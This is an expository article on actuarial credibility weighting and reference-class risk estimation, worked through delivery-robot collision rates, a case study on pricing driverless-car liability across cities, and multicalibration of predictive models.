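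The figure of 460 is an assumption about how much classes differ. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, v is close to the average rate, here 0.005. A k of 460 then means the true rates of classes like this one average 5 per 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 per 1,000. The table shows how the estimate changes with that assumption, and how it would change if the next rainy night trip ended in a collision.

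| Standard deviation between classes, per 1,000 | k | Z for 40 trips | Estimate now, per 1,000 | Estimate after a collision on trip 41, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,974 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 3.3 | 460 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 49 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 13.9 |

The estimate is lowest when classes differ most. If rates average 5 per 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, most classes must be nearly harmless and a few very dangerous. Forty trips without a collision then suggest that rainy nights belong to the harmless majority, but one collision would reverse that conclusion. An operator who chooses a small k because rain could make a huge difference will therefore get a lower risk estimate from this record. If the operator is specifically concerned that rain makes trips more dangerous, it should raise the complement.

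Bühlmann's credibility weight for a narrow class's data depends on how relevant the other data are as well as on how much data the narrow class has. Feldblum points out that sparse, volatile data can get a high weight when nothing better is available, and plentiful data can get a lower weight when other sources are equally good.

### Unequal exposures and Bayesian models

Bühlmann's original model assumes that each observation period involves the same exposure. This is rarely true of a business whose fleet grows or shrinks. In 1970, Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the model to unequal exposures. If a class has m units of exposure in total, its average rate per unit has a chance variance of v/m, so the weight becomes

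Z = m/(m + k).

Dean gives an exercise about a company that insured 9 vehicles in one year, 12 in the next and 15 in the third, with 5, 4 and 4 claims. Its record is therefore 13 claims in 36 vehicle-years, or 0.36 per vehicle. The average across all policyholders is 0.5 claims per vehicle, and their true rates have a variance of 0.05. Claims are Poisson, so the average variance in a vehicle's yearly claims equals the average rate of 0.5. Dividing this by 0.05 gives k = 10. The company's own record gets a weight of 36/(36 + 10), or 0.78, and the overall average gets the rest, so the estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle. With 18 vehicles in the fourth year, the insurer should expect about seven claims.

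A Bayesian hierarchical model, which has at least two levels, can produce the same estimates. At the lower level, each class has its own collision rate, which determines how likely each trip is to end in a collision. At the upper level, the rates come from a distribution shared by all the classes. When both levels are fitted together, the estimates for classes with little data also use information from the other classes.

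For the robots, the upper level could be a beta distribution with a mean of 5 per 1,000 and a k of 460. This amounts to starting with 460 imaginary trips and 2.3 collisions. Adding the 40 real trips, which had no collisions, gives 2.3 collisions in 500 trips, which is again 4.6 per 1,000. Wallmann's calculation for Roland, the Austrian smoker, takes the same form, with a k of 18.8 and a weight of 0.68 on the sample of 32-year-olds.

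The two methods match exactly for this model and for several others in common use. In general, Bühlmann's formula gives the best estimate that is a linear function of the observed average, while the full Bayesian answer may be nonlinear. The Bayesian model also produces a distribution of possible rates. In the robot example, the chance under that distribution that the true rate on rainy nights exceeds 10 per 1,000 is about 6%. This is useful to a planner who wants to avoid serious risks as well as estimate the average.

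### Estimating k from the records

An operator with records for several classes can estimate k from the data. The variation within each class gives an estimate of v. Estimating a is harder, because the observed averages would differ by chance even if the true rates were equal. The usual method takes the variance of the observed averages and subtracts v/n, the part expected from chance.

With little data, the estimated variance between classes can come out negative, which is impossible for a real variance. In another of Dean's examples, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims over three years, and another has 3, 0 and 3. Their averages, 1 and 2, have a variance of 0.5. But the variance within each record is 3, so chance alone would give a three-year average a variance of 1. Subtracting that from 0.5 leaves −0.5. Venter says that actuaries typically set Z to zero in such cases, which amounts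 to assuming that the classes don't differ.

Even when k can be estimated, the estimate can be badly wrong. Venter simulated six years of losses for nine risks whose true rates were known. The correct weight was 0.507, but the weights estimated from three simulations were 0.101, 0.557 and 0.789. Their average was close to the correct value, but a real insurer has only one history. Estimates from the robots' records would probably be worse, since most classes would have few collisions or none.

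Judgement is therefore hard to avoid. An operator might do better to ask engineers how much collision rates typically vary between kinds of night, convert the answer into k, and try a range of values, as in the table above.

### Choosing the complement

When Z is 0.08, the complement supplies 92% of the weight. Boor, in *The Complement of Credibility*, the paper to which Feldblum was responding, argues that it deserves at least as much attention as the class's own data. Boor proposes six criteria for a good complement:

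1. It predicts next year's average losses accurately.
2. It is unbiased, so it is not consistently too high or too low.
3. Its errors are independent of the errors in the class's own data.
4. The data are available.
5. It is easy to calculate.
6. Its relationship to the class is easy to explain.

Boor supports the first and third criteria with a formula. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the typical errors of the own rate and the complement, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. If both are unbiased and Z has its best value, the expected squared error of the blend is

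τ₁²τ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (τ₁² + τ₂² − 2ρτ₁τ₂).

Swapping τ₁ and τ₂ leaves the result unchanged, so improving the data from the broader class helps as much as improving the thin data. If the two errors are equally large and independent, blending halves the squared error. If they have a correlation of 0.5, blending reduces the squared error by only a quarter.

The criteria can conflict. In one of Boor's examples, a class of 100 exposure units had losses of $50 per unit over the past year. Its rate group had losses of $55 per unit across 800 units, and all the groups together had $68 across 2,700 units. The grand total has less random error because it covers more customers, but the rate group should have less bias because its risks are more like those in the class. Boor chooses the rate group's $55, judging that the grand total is about $15 too high for this class. Boor also rejects the class's three-year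 figure of $64 because it includes the same year as the $50, so the two aren't independent.

A more elaborate complement can reduce the bias, but it takes more work to calculate and explain. Harwayne's method, which actuaries developed for workers' compensation insurance, borrows data on the same class from other states and adjusts for differences in the general level of losses. In Boor's example, class 1 has losses of $2.00 per unit in state S, $3.67 in state T and $2.22 in state U. The actuary first calculates what the average loss in T and U would be if they had the same mix of classes as S. The results are $3.88 and $3.42, compared with $2.86 in S. The actuary then multiplies losses in T by 2.86/3.88 and those in U by 2.86/3.42. This gives class 1 figures of $2.70 and $1.86, and their average, weighted by exposure, is $2.39. Without the adjustment, it would have been $3.13.

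The robot's operator could do the same with records from another city. Suppose robots there have 12 collisions per 1,000 trips on rainy nights. With the first city's mix of trips, their overall rate would be 2.1 per 1,000, which is 1.5 times the first city's 1.4. Dividing 12 by 1.5 gives a complement of 8 per 1,000, and the blended estimate rises from 4.6 to about 7.4. This complement reflects both darkness and rain, but it assumes that whatever makes the other city more dangerous raises the collision rate by the same factor on every kind of trip.

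Another way to reduce bias is to borrow the change in a broader class instead of its level. Boor simulated a broader class whose losses grew by about 10% a year and a narrower class whose true losses were always half as large. Blending the narrower class's data with the broader class's average made the estimates consistently too high. Applying the broader class's percentage change to the narrower class's existing rate also gave estimates that were too high at first, but the bias soon disappeared.

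Feldblum accepts most of Boor's criteria but says that independence from the class's own data matters most when those data may be biased. Suppose a small class has only five businesses in a state, which may be safer or more dangerous than is typical. Last year's premium reflects the same five businesses, so blending it with this year's losses won't correct the bias, but data on 150 similar businesses in other states might. In a small car insurance class of 500 drivers, the main concern is chance variation, and last year's premium is reasonable to blend in.

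The rainy night trips resemble the five businesses. The dispatcher sent robots out only in drizzle, so an earlier estimate based on some of the same trips would share their bias. More trips in drizzle would raise Z but wouldn't remove the bias either.

Feldblum also questions looking for a single best complement. From a Bayesian point of view, every relevant set of data should get some weight. The original workers' compensation procedure combined the state's own losses, the adjusted national losses and the current rate. If the state's losses got a weight of 40%, the national losses could get at most half of the remainder, or 30%, and the current rate got the rest. The robot's operator could likewise combine data from rainy nights with data from both night trips and rainy trips, as long as the operator allowed for the records these data sets share.

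### The US standard for credibility

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013) sets out what actuaries should consider when they blend data in this way. It calls the other data "relevant experience", meaning data the actuary judges predictive of the risk under study. Relevant experience should resemble the thin data in characteristics such as demographics, type of coverage, and the frequency and size of claims. If it doesn't, and the actuary can't adjust it so that it does, the actuary should not use it.

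Because the general night rate mostly reflects dry nights, an operator following the standard would have to show that rain makes little difference, adjust the rate for rain, or find another complement. A lack of better data would not justify using the night rate unchanged.

Actuaries should also consider how much of the subject experience is included in the relevant experience. The overlap is trivial for the robots, because 40 rainy trips are only 0.4% of 10,000 night trips. But if a class supplied 40% of the broader data, a nominal Z of 0.5 would give its own record a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The simplest solution is to remove the class from the broader data before blending.

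Where no relevant experience exists, the standard's only guidance is that actuaries should use professional judgement, taking account of any subject experience they have. It prescribes no formula in other cases either, so an actuary may assign full, partial or zero credibility without a rigorous mathematical model. Actuaries should also consider whether parts of either data set are unrepresentative of the whole, and balance homogeneity against the amount of data, which is the same trade-off as between narrowness and precision.

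Actuaries should disclose the procedure they used, and any material changes from earlier procedures, whenever they judge disclosure appropriate, which leaves them considerable discretion. Feldblum quotes a prominent pricing actuary who said in 1988 that, when in need of a higher rate, "I choose a credibility factor that gives me a higher rate". An operator under pressure to keep its robots running could likewise choose a factor that gives a lower risk estimate. Fixing k and the complement before looking at the class's own results, and recording both, would make this harder.

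The Actuarial Standards Board adopted the first version of standard No. 25 in 1996 and the current one in December 2013, and had not revised it again by mid-2026. The board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes work on many other standards, including the one on risk classification, but not on No. 25. Its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* include no proposed revision, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB News* shows no action on the standard up to 3 June 2026.

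### When the classes are not exchangeable

Bühlmann's derivation treats the true rate in each class as a random draw from one population. The classes are then exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any outcomes, an analyst would have the same expectations for every class. This assumption justifies pulling the estimate for a class with little data towards the average of the others.

In group life insurance, an industry with few employees may have no deaths for years, and a single death can move it from the best risk group to the worst. To prevent this, van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, apply the Bühlmann–Straub model to each industry's ratio of actual to expected deaths before sorting the industries into groups. On data from a large European insurer, this gave more stable and usable groups than two methods without this step. The model assumes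 that the industries' hidden risk characteristics are independent and identically distributed. This is reasonable if nobody knows in advance which industries are more dangerous than their expected deaths suggest, but less so for a small mining industry if the expected deaths account only for age and sex.

Rainy nights are not exchangeable with other nights if engineers already know that wet streets make the robots' cameras less reliable. Suppose the true rate on rainy nights is 20 per 1,000. With a k of 460 and a complement of 5, the blended estimate after 40 trips would average only 0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 5 = 6.2 per 1,000. It would average 18 only after about 3,000 trips and 60 collisions. Bühlmann's formula would give a typical error of about 3.2 per 1,000 after 40 trips, because it assumes that rainy nights vary no more than the other classes do, but the real error would average nearly 14.

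Forty trips are too few to reveal the problem, but the operator can test whether earlier classes of a similar kind behaved like the rest. Suppose it has already started night service in ten new districts, with 600 trips in each. At 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, it would have expected 30. Chance and the differences between classes implied by a k of 460 give that total a standard deviation of about 8. A count of 35 would be unremarkable, but 55 would be strong evidence that new districts are more dangerous than established ones. If the count were 55, the operator should use the rate in the ten new districts, about 9 per 1,000, as the complement for the eleventh.

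Early workers' compensation actuaries learned from experience that such differences are hard to predict. According to Feldblum, they used data from Massachusetts, one of the first states with a compensation system, to set rates in other states. If Massachusetts paid injured workers two thirds of their wages and another state paid 60%, they multiplied the Massachusetts rates by 0.9. They also adjusted for details such as maximum benefits and the duration of payments, but the results were often wrong. Actuaries might calculate that one state's losses should be 25% higher than another's when they turned out to be 15% lower, because the states also differed in ways that were hard to measure, such as how often lawyers got involved in claims.

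Harwayne's method avoids this problem by measuring the overall difference between states from their actual losses. But it still assumes that the hidden factors affect all classes equally. Feldblum explains that this assumption fails for car insurance. Young unmarried men might cost five times the average in a state where injured people can sue the driver at fault, but only three times the average in one that restricts such lawsuits. Multiplying every class's rate by the same number would therefore give the wrong rate for young men. Differences between cities could cause the same problem for robots, for instance if poor drainage made one city more dangerous only when it rained.

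A shift can also make a class's own data misleading. If the robots had made 10,000 rainy night trips with old software, Bühlmann's formula would give those trips a weight of 0.96, even though a new release might have changed the risk. The weight rises with the number of observations, and the formula assumes that the true rate stays the same.

Venter describes a version in which the true rate drifts by a random amount each year. Suppose the first year's data get a weight of 20%. Without drift, the weight on each new year falls to about 17% in the second year, 14% in the third and 7% in the tenth, because the accumulated estimate becomes more reliable. If the variance of the yearly drift is one twentieth of the variance of a single year's figure, each new year keeps a weight of 20%, and the influence of older years shrinks by a fifth annually. This version suits gradual changes, such as those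 in traffic, better than sudden ones, such as software releases.

A hierarchical model does not have to assume that all classes come from one population. Its upper level can include known features, so that each class's estimate is pulled towards the rate expected for classes with the same features. The appendix to the US standard describes such models as an emerging practice. For the robots, a hierarchical model could use the classes with more data to estimate separate effects for darkness and rain. If rainy trips at all hours have 4 collisions per 1,000 and the two effects multiply, the complement for rainy nights is about 14 per 1,000, as in Pollock's formula. With a weight of 0.08 on the 40 uneventful trips, the estimate becomes 13 per 1,000, nearly three times the original 4.6. Like Pollock's figure, this estimate would be too low if rain were more dangerous in the dark.

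## A worked case: crash risk for driverless cars in a new city

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When it enters a new one, its insurer has to set a premium before the cars have carried any passengers there. The available records come from other cities, earlier software and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) addresses this problem with a model that relies most on records from similar cities. An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, hours and places in which an automated driving system is meant to work.

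Insurers and regulators also compare driverless cars with human drivers, and the human crash rate is a base rate that depends on the choice of reference class. Changing that class, or the definition of a crash, can make the same cars look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

### Which drivers, roads and hours

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure covers all drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, including drunk and distracted ones, because the company wants to measure its effect on current traffic.

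Someone choosing between driverless cars and new cars with human drivers would need a narrower reference class than all human-driven cars. Jang cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven cars in general. Compared with recent models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so narrowing the class made little difference. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but Waymo points out that nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

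The choice of roads matters more, because Waymo's taxis spend more of their time in busy commercial districts than other cars do. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there. This raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in the county that includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

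The weights have to change as a service grows. Waymo's first test area in San Francisco had a human crash rate below the county average. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate on the streets its cars used was more than 30% above average, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

Waymo's cars also drive more at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, depending on the day and the severity. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that benchmark, but the reduction would have been between 69% and 75% if measured against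 the unadjusted average.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo employees developed them, and they usually make the company's record look better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used neither. Across 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

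The independent study and Waymo's own data both show that Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they give very different human rates for the same city. The table shows human injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate.

| City | Human rate, independent study | Waymo's reduction | Human rate, Waymo's data | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
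| Phoenix | 1.33 | 81% | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 76% | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 77% | 2.49 | 65% |

San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate in the independent study but the highest in Waymo's data. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, and counted only police-recorded crashes. Waymo uses only the counties where it operates, adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, and weights the result by where its cars drive. Either figure could be right for its own purpose, but an insurer who confused them would misjudge human drivers' crash risk by a factor of five.

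### Which crashes count

Police records leave out many minor collisions. Federal rules require operators of automated cars to report crashes, and until June 2025 those rules covered almost any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes, they answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, together 22%.

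The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's cars had 372 reported crashes while driving with no human operator. The researchers considered 25 of these clearly reportable to the police and 39 possibly reportable. Counting all 372 over about 50 million miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the human rate of 4.06. Counting the 64 clear and possible cases gives the published reduction of 68%, and counting only the 25 clear ones gives a reduction of 88%.

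Tows are a poor measure of crash severity for automated cars, although a fixed threshold like whether a car needed a tow truck may seem more objective. Operators tow any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found the effect of this in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) from all operators. Only the automated car needed a tow in 791 of the crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159. A rule that counted significant injuries, airbag deployments and all tows would include 43% of the crashes. If the only tows it counted were those of the other vehicle, it would include 16%.

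Empty cars also distort the comparison. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. In Jang's comparison of crash severity, 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Whether to remove this effect depends on the purpose of the estimate. Empty trips put fewer people at risk, but an insurer covering passengers needs the rate for occupied cars.

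For a liability insurer, the relevant event is a claim. Jang's pricing paper puts reported crashes at about 5.4 per million miles and liability claims at about 0.43. Many reported crashes are minor or someone else's fault. The pricing model still uses crash reports because they are public and far more numerous. At 0.43 claims per million miles, Austin's 7.29 million miles in the study would have produced about three claims, compared with 74 reported crashes. The insurer therefore has to choose between a small sample of claims and a much larger sample of crashes that often don't lead to claims.

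### Four cities and 648 crashes

Jang analyses 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. The federal reports contain no mileage, so Jang estimates it from totals that Waymo publishes. The estimate is about 116 million miles, which gives 5.59 crashes per million miles, slightly above the 5.4 quoted in the paper's discussion.

The paper first applies the Bühlmann–Straub weight, m/(m + K), where m is a city's mileage in millions. It does not state K, but about 55.9 million miles reproduces all four published weights. Phoenix gets 46.62/(46.62 + 55.9) = 0.455, and Austin gets 7.29/(7.29 + 55.9) = 0.115. Each city's remaining weight goes to the overall rate of 5.59.

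| City | Miles (millions) | Weight | Crashes | Own rate per million | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 0.455 | 134 | 2.90 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 0.394 | 254 | 6.98 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 0.315 | 186 | 7.23 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.29 | 0.115 | 74 | 10.15 | 6.12 |

(Phoenix's rate should be 2.87, since 134/46.62 = 2.87, but the difference is too small to matter.)

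Austin's own record has so little weight that the city's estimate is almost the same as that of Los Angeles. For a city with no driverless miles, such as Boston, the formula returns the overall rate of 5.59, whether or not the other cities resemble Boston.

### Borrowing from similar cities

Jang therefore uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. The logarithm of the crash rate is the sum of an overall level, the effects of six recorded features, an effect for the city, an effect for the software version, and an adjustment for each combination of city and version. The features are the share of main roads, the density of junctions, the share of junctions with signals, rain, fog, and night driving.

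The city effects are not independent, as they would be in an ordinary hierarchical model. Two cities' effects are correlated according to how similar the cities are, which the paper measures in these steps:

1. Divide seven cities into 5,239 hexagonal cells and describe each by its roads, junctions, population, commuting, land use and past human crashes.
2. Train a small neural network to turn each description into a list of 32 numbers. Training brings the lists closer together for cells whose human crash rates are within 10% of each other, and pushes other lists apart.
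3. Average the lists over each city's cells, then rescale the result to a standard length.
4. Calculate the similarity of two cities as S = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between their lists and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The paper sets ℓ so that the median similarity is 0.5. The similarity is then 0.87 between Boston and San Francisco, 0.80 between Miami and San Francisco, and 0.76 between Denver and Austin.

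Suppose San Francisco were the only city with data and its city effect were known to raise the crash rate by 25%. If Miami's similarity to San Francisco were 0.80, Miami's expected effect would be 0.80 times as large on the logarithmic scale, a 20% increase. The variance of Miami's effect would fall by 0.80², or 64%. For a city with a similarity of zero, San Francisco's data wouldn't change the estimate. When several cities have data, the model also accounts for how similar they are to one another, so that two nearly identical cities don't count as two independent sources.

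The paper gives these forecasts of reported crashes per million miles, before any local driving.

| New city | Most similar city with data | Similarity | Median forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 0.87 | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom, which is too wide to price a policy. Jang says a forecast is more precise when the new city is more like one where the cars already operate and that existing city has more data. But Denver has the narrowest interval, although its closest match is the least similar of the three and has the fewest miles. This may be partly because Denver is also fairly similar to Phoenix, which has the most miles.

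The federal file already contains some Waymo crashes in Miami, but without reliable mileage for the city, nobody can turn them into a rate to compare with the forecast.

### Checking the forecasts

All three medians are well below 2.90 per million miles, the lowest rate among the four cities with data. The calculations below use the published figures to check this and other results, and are not in Jang's paper.

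The medians may be low because the paper's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of software version. About 99% of the crashes involved one version, which has an estimated effect of 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, multiplying the crash rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Without this effect, the model's overall level is e^0.02, or 1.02 crashes per million miles. With it, the level is about 6.2, close to the observed 5.59.

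Multiplying the forecasts by 6.1 gives medians of about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, all within the range of the observed city rates. These corrections are rough because errors in the version effect and the overall level partly cancel. A proper correction would add the version effect to every simulated draw and recalculate the intervals.

Leaving the effect out could make sense if Waymo entered the new city with entirely new software, which might be better or worse than average. But the interval would then have to include the large variation between versions, which the formula also leaves out.

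The same omission affects the paper's example of how forecasts change with local data. Jang treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad result. At the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles, a new city would have more than three over that distance about 81% of the time.

The city similarities, which are the paper's main innovation, hardly affect the medians. The fitted city effects range only from −0.02 to 0.09, so borrowing them can't change a forecast much. The differences between Miami, Boston and Denver must come mainly from the six recorded features, but four cities provide little information about six effects. The data reduced the standard deviation of each effect only from 0.5 to between 0.34 and 0.47. The model also associates more night driving with fewer crashes, the opposite of what Scanlon and colleagues found for human drivers, though its estimate is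 too uncertain to count as evidence.

### Checking the mileage and the weights

Phoenix and Austin are the most similar pair of cities with data, with a similarity of 0.91, yet Phoenix has the lowest crash rate and Austin the highest. Part of the difference arises because Jang divides the 116 million miles among cities in proportion to their shares of all Waymo's driverless miles up to December 2025. Phoenix had driverless taxis years before Austin, so its share of all those miles is larger than its share of recent driving.

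Other published figures allow a better split of the 116 million miles between cities. Teoh and colleagues list each city's mileage up to the end of 2024, and Waymo publishes totals through June 2026. The difference is each city's mileage over the eighteen months that include the study period. Dividing the 116 million miles in those proportions changes the crash rates considerably.

| City | Miles in the paper (millions) | Rate per million | Revised miles (millions) | Revised rate per million |
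|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 36.2 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 34.9 | 3.8 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 33.8 | 5.5 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 11.2 | 6.6 |

Austin no longer stands out under the revised split. That split is also approximate, because the cities grew at different speeds during the eighteen months, but it is probably more accurate. Jang tests how the overall rate changes if the total is between 100 and 130 million miles, but not how city rates change if the split is wrong.

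The crashes and miles may not match either. The paper describes counting every Waymo crash with the automated system engaged, which would include crashes on test drives with a human supervisor, but its mileage covers only driverless trips. In the older records that Teoh and colleagues studied, nearly a quarter of Waymo's crashes were not fully driverless. The share is probably smaller now, but including any supervised crashes would make the driverless crash rate look too high.

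The credibility weights are also uncertain, because the paper contains two formulas that give very different answers. The second comes from a simplified version of the hierarchical model:

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1),

where N is the number of crashes in the city and τ is the standard deviation of the city effects on the logarithmic scale. The fitted scale is 0.38. Austin's 74 crashes give Nτ² = 74 × 0.38² ≈ 10.7, so its weight is 10.7/11.7, or about 0.91, instead of 0.115. If the average for all cities is 5.59, Austin's blended rate becomes 9.6 crashes per million miles instead of 6.12. The other three cities get weights of 0.95 to 0.97.

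The second formula assumes that crash counts within a city have only Poisson variation. On that assumption, 74 crashes determine Austin's rate to within about 12%, so the estimate needs little data from other cities. Jang's Bühlmann–Straub calculation instead measures how much the rate varies between software versions and quarters within each city. If the paper used the standard estimate of the variation between cities, a K of 56 million miles implies that the variance within cities is roughly 25 times the Poisson value.

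Crash rates change with the seasons, new districts and software releases, so a weight of 0.91 is probably too high. A weight of 0.115 may be too low, because Waymo publishes mileage by place but not by software version, and splitting the miles wrongly between versions would create false variation within each city. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on either weight for Austin.

### Leaving out one city at a time

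Jang leaves out each city in turn, fits the models to the other three, and tests how well they forecast the number of crashes in the missing city. This is a harder test than leaving out random crashes, which would come from cities the models already had data for, and it is closer to the insurer's problem. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual number of crashes, so scores closer to zero are better.

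| Model | Total score for four cities |
|---|---|
| One crash rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Separate city effects, no similarity | −28.2 |
| Similarity in human crash rates | −29.6 |
| Similarity learned by the neural network | −30.2 |
| Similarity in recorded features | −30.2 |

Most of the gap between the first model and the others comes from Phoenix. The other three cities had 514 crashes in 69.4 million miles, or 7.4 per million. At that rate, Phoenix would have had about 345 crashes, but it had 134. The model with one rate treats 7.4 as almost certain and scores −86.9 on Phoenix alone. The partly pooled models allow cities to differ, so their forecasts cover a much wider range. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that their central forecasts are accurate.

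The model that lost to partial pooling assumes that every city has the same rate. This is complete pooling, though the paper's abstract calls it "no pooling". A model with no pooling would estimate each city's rate from that city's data alone, so it couldn't forecast a city missing from the data.

The test gives no reason to prefer the learned similarity. It did slightly worse than ignoring similarity and about as well as a simple comparison of recorded features. These differences are small, and the ranking of the partly pooled models changed when Jang refitted them with different random numbers.

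Four cities may be too few to reveal an advantage from learned similarities. Jang examines this with simulated data in which those similarities are correct by construction. With 648 crashes in four cities, about a quarter of the simulated tests still showed no advantage over ignoring similarity. More crashes in the same cities would not solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on which four city effects happen to occur. In another simulation, with 40 crashes per city, the learned similarity needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of beating the comparison of recorded features.

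Twelve is therefore the number needed if the learned similarities are right, but the simulation provides no evidence that they are. The neural network learns from human crashes, so it may miss hazards that mainly affect automated cars. Jang mentions construction zones and emergency vehicles as possible examples.

A test with twelve cities may soon be possible. Besides the four cities in the study, the federal file already lists Waymo crashes in nine others, including Atlanta, Dallas and Miami. But researchers lack mileage data for most of those nine, and federal rules do not require operators to report it.

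## Checking one model against many classes at once

A program that estimates risk for thousands of trips a day usually relies on a trained model rather than a list of reference classes. The model groups trips only implicitly, by giving similar predictions to trips with similar features. People can test it on any class with enough records by comparing its average prediction for the class with the observed frequency. A model that passes this test on many overlapping classes is multicalibrated. Its designers must still decide which classes to test, even though they don't have to pick a single class for each trip.

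Passing the test on one class proves little. As Höltgen points out, a model that always predicts the overall rate is calibrated too. For the delivery robots, such a model would predict the same rate for every trip, 1.4 collisions per 1,000, which is correct on average over the whole log but far too low at night.

### Correcting a model class by class

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to protect minority groups from systematically wrong predictions. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

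1. Look for a class in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Shift every prediction in that class by the difference, then return to step 1.

It stops when every class passes.

Suppose the robots' log records 100,000 trips with 140 collisions. The 10,000 night trips had 50 collisions, the 5,000 trips in rain had 20, and the 40 rainy night trips had none. The program tests four classes (day, night, dry and rain) and allows a difference of 0.2 per 1,000. This tolerance ignores chance error to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows the predictions per 1,000 trips after each correction.

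| Correction | Dry day | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Add 3.6 to night trips | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Subtract 0.4 from day trips | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Add 3.0 to trips in rain | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

All four classes now pass. The last correction raised the average prediction for day trips to 1.17, which is within the tolerance of the observed rate of 1.

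Each correction also reduces the model's average squared error. Let p be a prediction and y the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none), and suppose the observed frequency in a class exceeds the average prediction by Δ. Adding Δ to each prediction changes its squared error from (p − y)² to

(p − y)² + 2Δ(p − y) + Δ².

The average of p − y in the class is −Δ, so the average squared error there changes by −2Δ² + Δ² = −Δ². If the class contains a share μ of all cases, the average squared error over all cases falls by μΔ².

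The process has to stop because each correction lowers the squared error, which starts at some value E and can't drop below zero. If every tested class has a share of at least μ and every correction is larger than ε, there can be at most E/(με²) corrections. This limit is very loose. For the robots it is 0.0014/(0.05 × 0.0002²), or about 700,000 corrections, but three were enough.

The corrected model adds the effects of darkness and rain to put the risk on rainy nights at 8 per 1,000, although the program never tested that class. If the program had instead multiplied the predictions in each failing class by a factor, it would have ended at about 19 per 1,000 for rainy nights and still passed all four tests. Many different models can therefore be multicalibrated on the same classes. The forty trips are too few to show which model is right.

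Adding rainy nights to the tested classes would make the program cut the prediction from 8 to zero, which is an absurd estimate even though it would reduce the squared error on the log. Each tested class therefore needs a minimum number of trips. Measuring a rate of 5 per 1,000 to within 1 per 1,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 trips. This number grows slowly as more classes are tested at once. To keep the same confidence for 1,000 classes together, each needs about four times as many trips, and for a million classes, about eight times as many.

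The full definition of multicalibration is stricter than the four tests above because it also divides each class by predicted value. Among night trips with a prediction of 5 per 1,000, for example, about 5 per 1,000 must end in a collision. Researchers often call the version without this division "multiaccuracy".

The program MCBoost can find the classes without anyone listing them by hand. It fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the errors of the model under test. If the tree can predict those errors on records held back for checking, it has found a group of cases with a systematic error, and MCBoost corrects the predictions for that group. It then fits a new tree to the remaining errors.

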